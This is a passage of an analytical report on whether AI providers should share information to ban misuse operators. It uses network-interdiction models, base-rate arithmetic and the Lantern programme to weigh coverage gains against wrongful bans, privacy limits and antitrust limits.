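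In their tests, the second interdictor had a budget of 10 units. Helping a current victim leave cost 3 units, and preventing a recruitment cost 1. The second interdictor spent more of its budget on current victims when the first interdictor's budget was small, and shifted towards prevention as that budget grew, because each removal gave traffickers another reason to recruit. In a network with 20 victims and eight potential recruits, the second interdictor protected all eight recruits when the first interdictor's budget was at its highest.

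Kosmas and colleagues found that adding a second, cooperating interdictor sharply limited how much flow the traffickers regained. But part of the improvement must come from the second interdictor's extra budget rather than from cooperation. The pool of potential recruits was also small enough for one interdictor to cover completely. An AI provider can't work through a list of everyone who might open an account, and an operator who fails to sign up under one identity can try another.

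The trafficking model also includes a limited form of exposure. Arresting a trafficker normally takes 8 units of resources, but this can fall to 4 if enough of the trafficker's victims leave, because they may help the police build a case. Similarly, a ban by Provider A could make the same operator easier to find at Provider B. If B's staff need 20 hours to investigate an operator from scratch but 5 hours with a good tip, they can investigate four times as many operators with tips in the same time.

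Timing is harder to include. In Kosmas and colleagues' model, both sides still plan before the first period, and the operator still responds last. Kosmas and colleagues mention a model by Sefair and Smith in which the two sides take turns, but its operator looks for a short path and can't add links. In Ketkov and Prokopyev's work, the interdictor learns the network by watching which path the evader takes. Two providers that pooled their observations would learn faster about an operator who used both.

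### Does planning together reduce the flow?

Cooperation can mean joint decisions as well as shared information. In *Measuring the Impact of Coordination in Disrupting Illicit Trafficking Supply Chains*, Wilt (2019) compared agencies that plan together with agencies that each attack their own part of a network.

In a small example, a drug supplier sends 6 units through intermediaries and dealers to users. A federal agency, the state police and the local police each cut the link that looks most valuable in their own tier. The flow falls only to 3, partly because the state police cut a link that the federal agency's cut has already emptied. If the three agencies plan together, they can reduce the flow to 2 with only two cuts.

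Wilt then modelled the heroin trade from growing regions in Mexico and Colombia to American cities, using government estimates. Five agencies each controlled one tier, with enough budget to cut 2.5% or 5% of it. The table shows how much lower the flow was, on average, when all five planned together than when each worked alone.

| Number of routes between tiers | 2.5% budget | 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
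| Many | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Medium | 5.2% | 16.6% |
| Few | 10.5% | 22.3% |

Planning together helped most when there were few routes, because agencies working alone were then more likely to attack the same path twice. Wilt also ranks smaller alliances, but two different pairs of agencies have identical results in 28 of the 30 tests. This looks like a copying error, so the ranking is less reliable than the results for all five agencies.

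These gains probably don't carry over to most AI bans. Wilt's agencies control successive stages of the same route, so one agency's removal can make another's redundant. AI providers mostly control parallel routes. If two providers each close accounts on their own service, neither wastes effort, and a joint plan would include the same closures. Routes with several stages are an exception. For example, a reseller may need a website, a way to take payments and accounts with a provider, and the companies that control those stages could waste effort by all acting against the same reseller.

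When routes are parallel, providers gain mainly by learning which accounts to close. Wilt leaves for future research the case in which agencies share their plans but decide separately. That case is the closest to AI companies, which exchange findings and then make their own decisions. Wilt describes earlier research on repairing damaged infrastructure in which sharing information was valuable even without central control, though central control worked best.

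### What the network leaves out

A network model starts with a set of nodes, each belonging to someone. An AI provider spends most of its effort working out who owns each account. When OpenAI tells Anthropic about a repeat operator, Anthropic's investigators must judge whether an account with a different email address and payment card belongs to the same person. They can't settle that by adding rounds of play or a larger budget to the model. The model can represent the answer with a probability such as q, but investigators would have to estimate it from cases where they later learned who owned the account.

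MFNIP-R also requires a list of every link the operator could add, but the operator can always create another identity that isn't on it. This problem is less serious for self-hosting than for consumer accounts, because hardware limits what a self-hosting operator can build.

AI companies also compete with each other, whereas the two interdictors in Kosmas and colleagues' model share a goal and know everything about each other's actions. The company that investigates an operator does the work, but much of the benefit from a tip may go to another company and its users. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to regulators and lawsuits. Researchers can model interdictors who pursue their own goals, but the results would depend on how much each company cares about misuse on a rival's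 service, which is hard to measure.

### Old indicators and new identities

Shared data loses value as operators replace their accounts, cards and servers. Suppose that the chance an indicator still matches after t days is

e^(−t/7).

On this seven-day scale, a tip has an 87% chance of matching if it arrives after one day, but only 14% after two weeks. The scale is invented, and real indicators will vary. A disposable email address may be useless within hours, while a habit of asking for exactly 50 posts may last for months.

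A tip is more likely to produce a match if it contains several indicators. If a two-week-old tip contains five, and each independently has a 14% chance of matching, at least one will match about half the time. The Tech Coalition encourages Lantern's participants to share several signals about the same person for this reason. It also wants them to prioritise recent events, because recipients have already dealt with the activity behind some signals. But if an operator starts again with entirely new details, none of the five indicators will match. The life-sciences platform's operator was back on Claude within days, even though Anthropic had shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

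Operators can change an email address more easily than their habits, but habits are harder for providers to share. A provider can search automatically for a known address, whereas someone has to turn a description of habits into a working detection. The habits may also look different on another service. In the dating-app case, a detection built for Claude's conversations would not have found the requests for profile pictures.

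The other weakness is that some providers are outside the arrangement. Suppose A and B have closed all the operator's accounts in the example, and the operator uses O to complete 50 tasks a day. If a third provider that receives no tips can handle another 40, the flow returns to 90, its level before the first ban. Sharing between A and B would then have moved the work elsewhere without reducing how much the operator completed.

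BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch in 2023, warned that social media offenders may similarly move to smaller platforms, because large companies have more staff and better methods. BSR also saw Lantern as a way to help those smaller platforms. The Frontier Model Forum intends to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. That would cover more companies but not every model, because some developers won't want to join and nobody can revoke an open-weight model.

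Sharing within a closed group of providers may still help if the services outside it are worse. An operator who needs a frontier model has few alternatives, and the Forum's six members include the developers of the strongest public models. Sharing should therefore be most useful against these operators, as linked bans are. It should help less against someone producing bulk messages, who can use almost any outside provider.

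### When a wrongful ban spreads

Shared data can also spread mistakes. BSR explains that signals lose context when companies share them. A phrase that looked suspicious in one conversation may be harmless in another, and the recipient can't see the original exchange. If several companies act on the same unfounded signal, an innocent person may lose access to all of their services.

Suppose each of five providers wrongly bans 1% of its legitimate users. If their mistakes were independent, one legitimate user in 10 billion would lose all five services. If the other four copied the first provider's decisions, it would be one in 100. The real rate falls between the two, because providers use similar methods even when they don't share data.

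When offenders are rare, false matches are more common than people tend to expect. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to known operators, and a shared indicator, such as a proxy server's address, matches 95% of the operators' accounts and 0.1% of everyone else's. It will flag 950 operators' accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one match in ten will be correct. The indicator is useful for deciding which accounts to review but far too weak to justify a ban.

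Lantern's rules require participants to investigate each signal and allow them to act only if they find a violation of their own policies. The programme does not enforce anything automatically. These rules protect users only if companies follow them. BSR warned that legal pressure might lead some companies to act on every signal they receive. A company with few reviewers might be tempted to do the same even without that pressure.

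The risk is probably greater for AI misuse than for much of what social media companies share. BSR expected more mistakes with behaviour such as grooming, which has unclear boundaries, than with known abuse images. Most AI misuse also tends to have unclear boundaries. The prompts behind the dating apps could have come from a legitimate companion service, and a security researcher may ask a model the same questions as a hacker. A second provider that sees only part of the activity may have to trust the first provider's judgement.

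Timing also affects the number of mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of its own bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If it had shared every ban immediately, other companies would have been told about those accounts before the appeals succeeded. A correction would then have to reach every recipient, and each would have to reverse its own decision. Deleting a shared signal does not restore an account that another company has closed. Lantern's participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 about accounts, though some deletions followed routine data-retention rules.

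Privacy limits what providers can share. Lantern's participants may share a signal only if doing so is necessary, proportionate, and allowed by the law and their published terms. BSR warned that governments might obtain the shared data through participating companies. An AI provider has to be especially careful because its evidence often consists of conversations. A distinctive prompt may be the best way to recognise an operator, but it may also contain details about victims or other innocent people.

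### Can competitors agree on whom to exclude?

Competition law also constrains data sharing, since rivals that jointly refuse to serve someone may appear to be organising a boycott. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. It also acknowledges that uncertainty about what companies are allowed to share can undermine sharing.

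Having each provider decide separately whether to ban an account reduces both the legal risk and the risk of wrongful bans. A provider that investigates a tip and finds a violation of its own rules has its own reason to close the account. The distillation cases are more sensitive because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with the companies sharing information about them. Evidence of fake identities and stolen payment cards gives each provider grounds to ban the accounts, whoever is behind them. A shared list of companies to refuse would be much harder to defend without that evidence.
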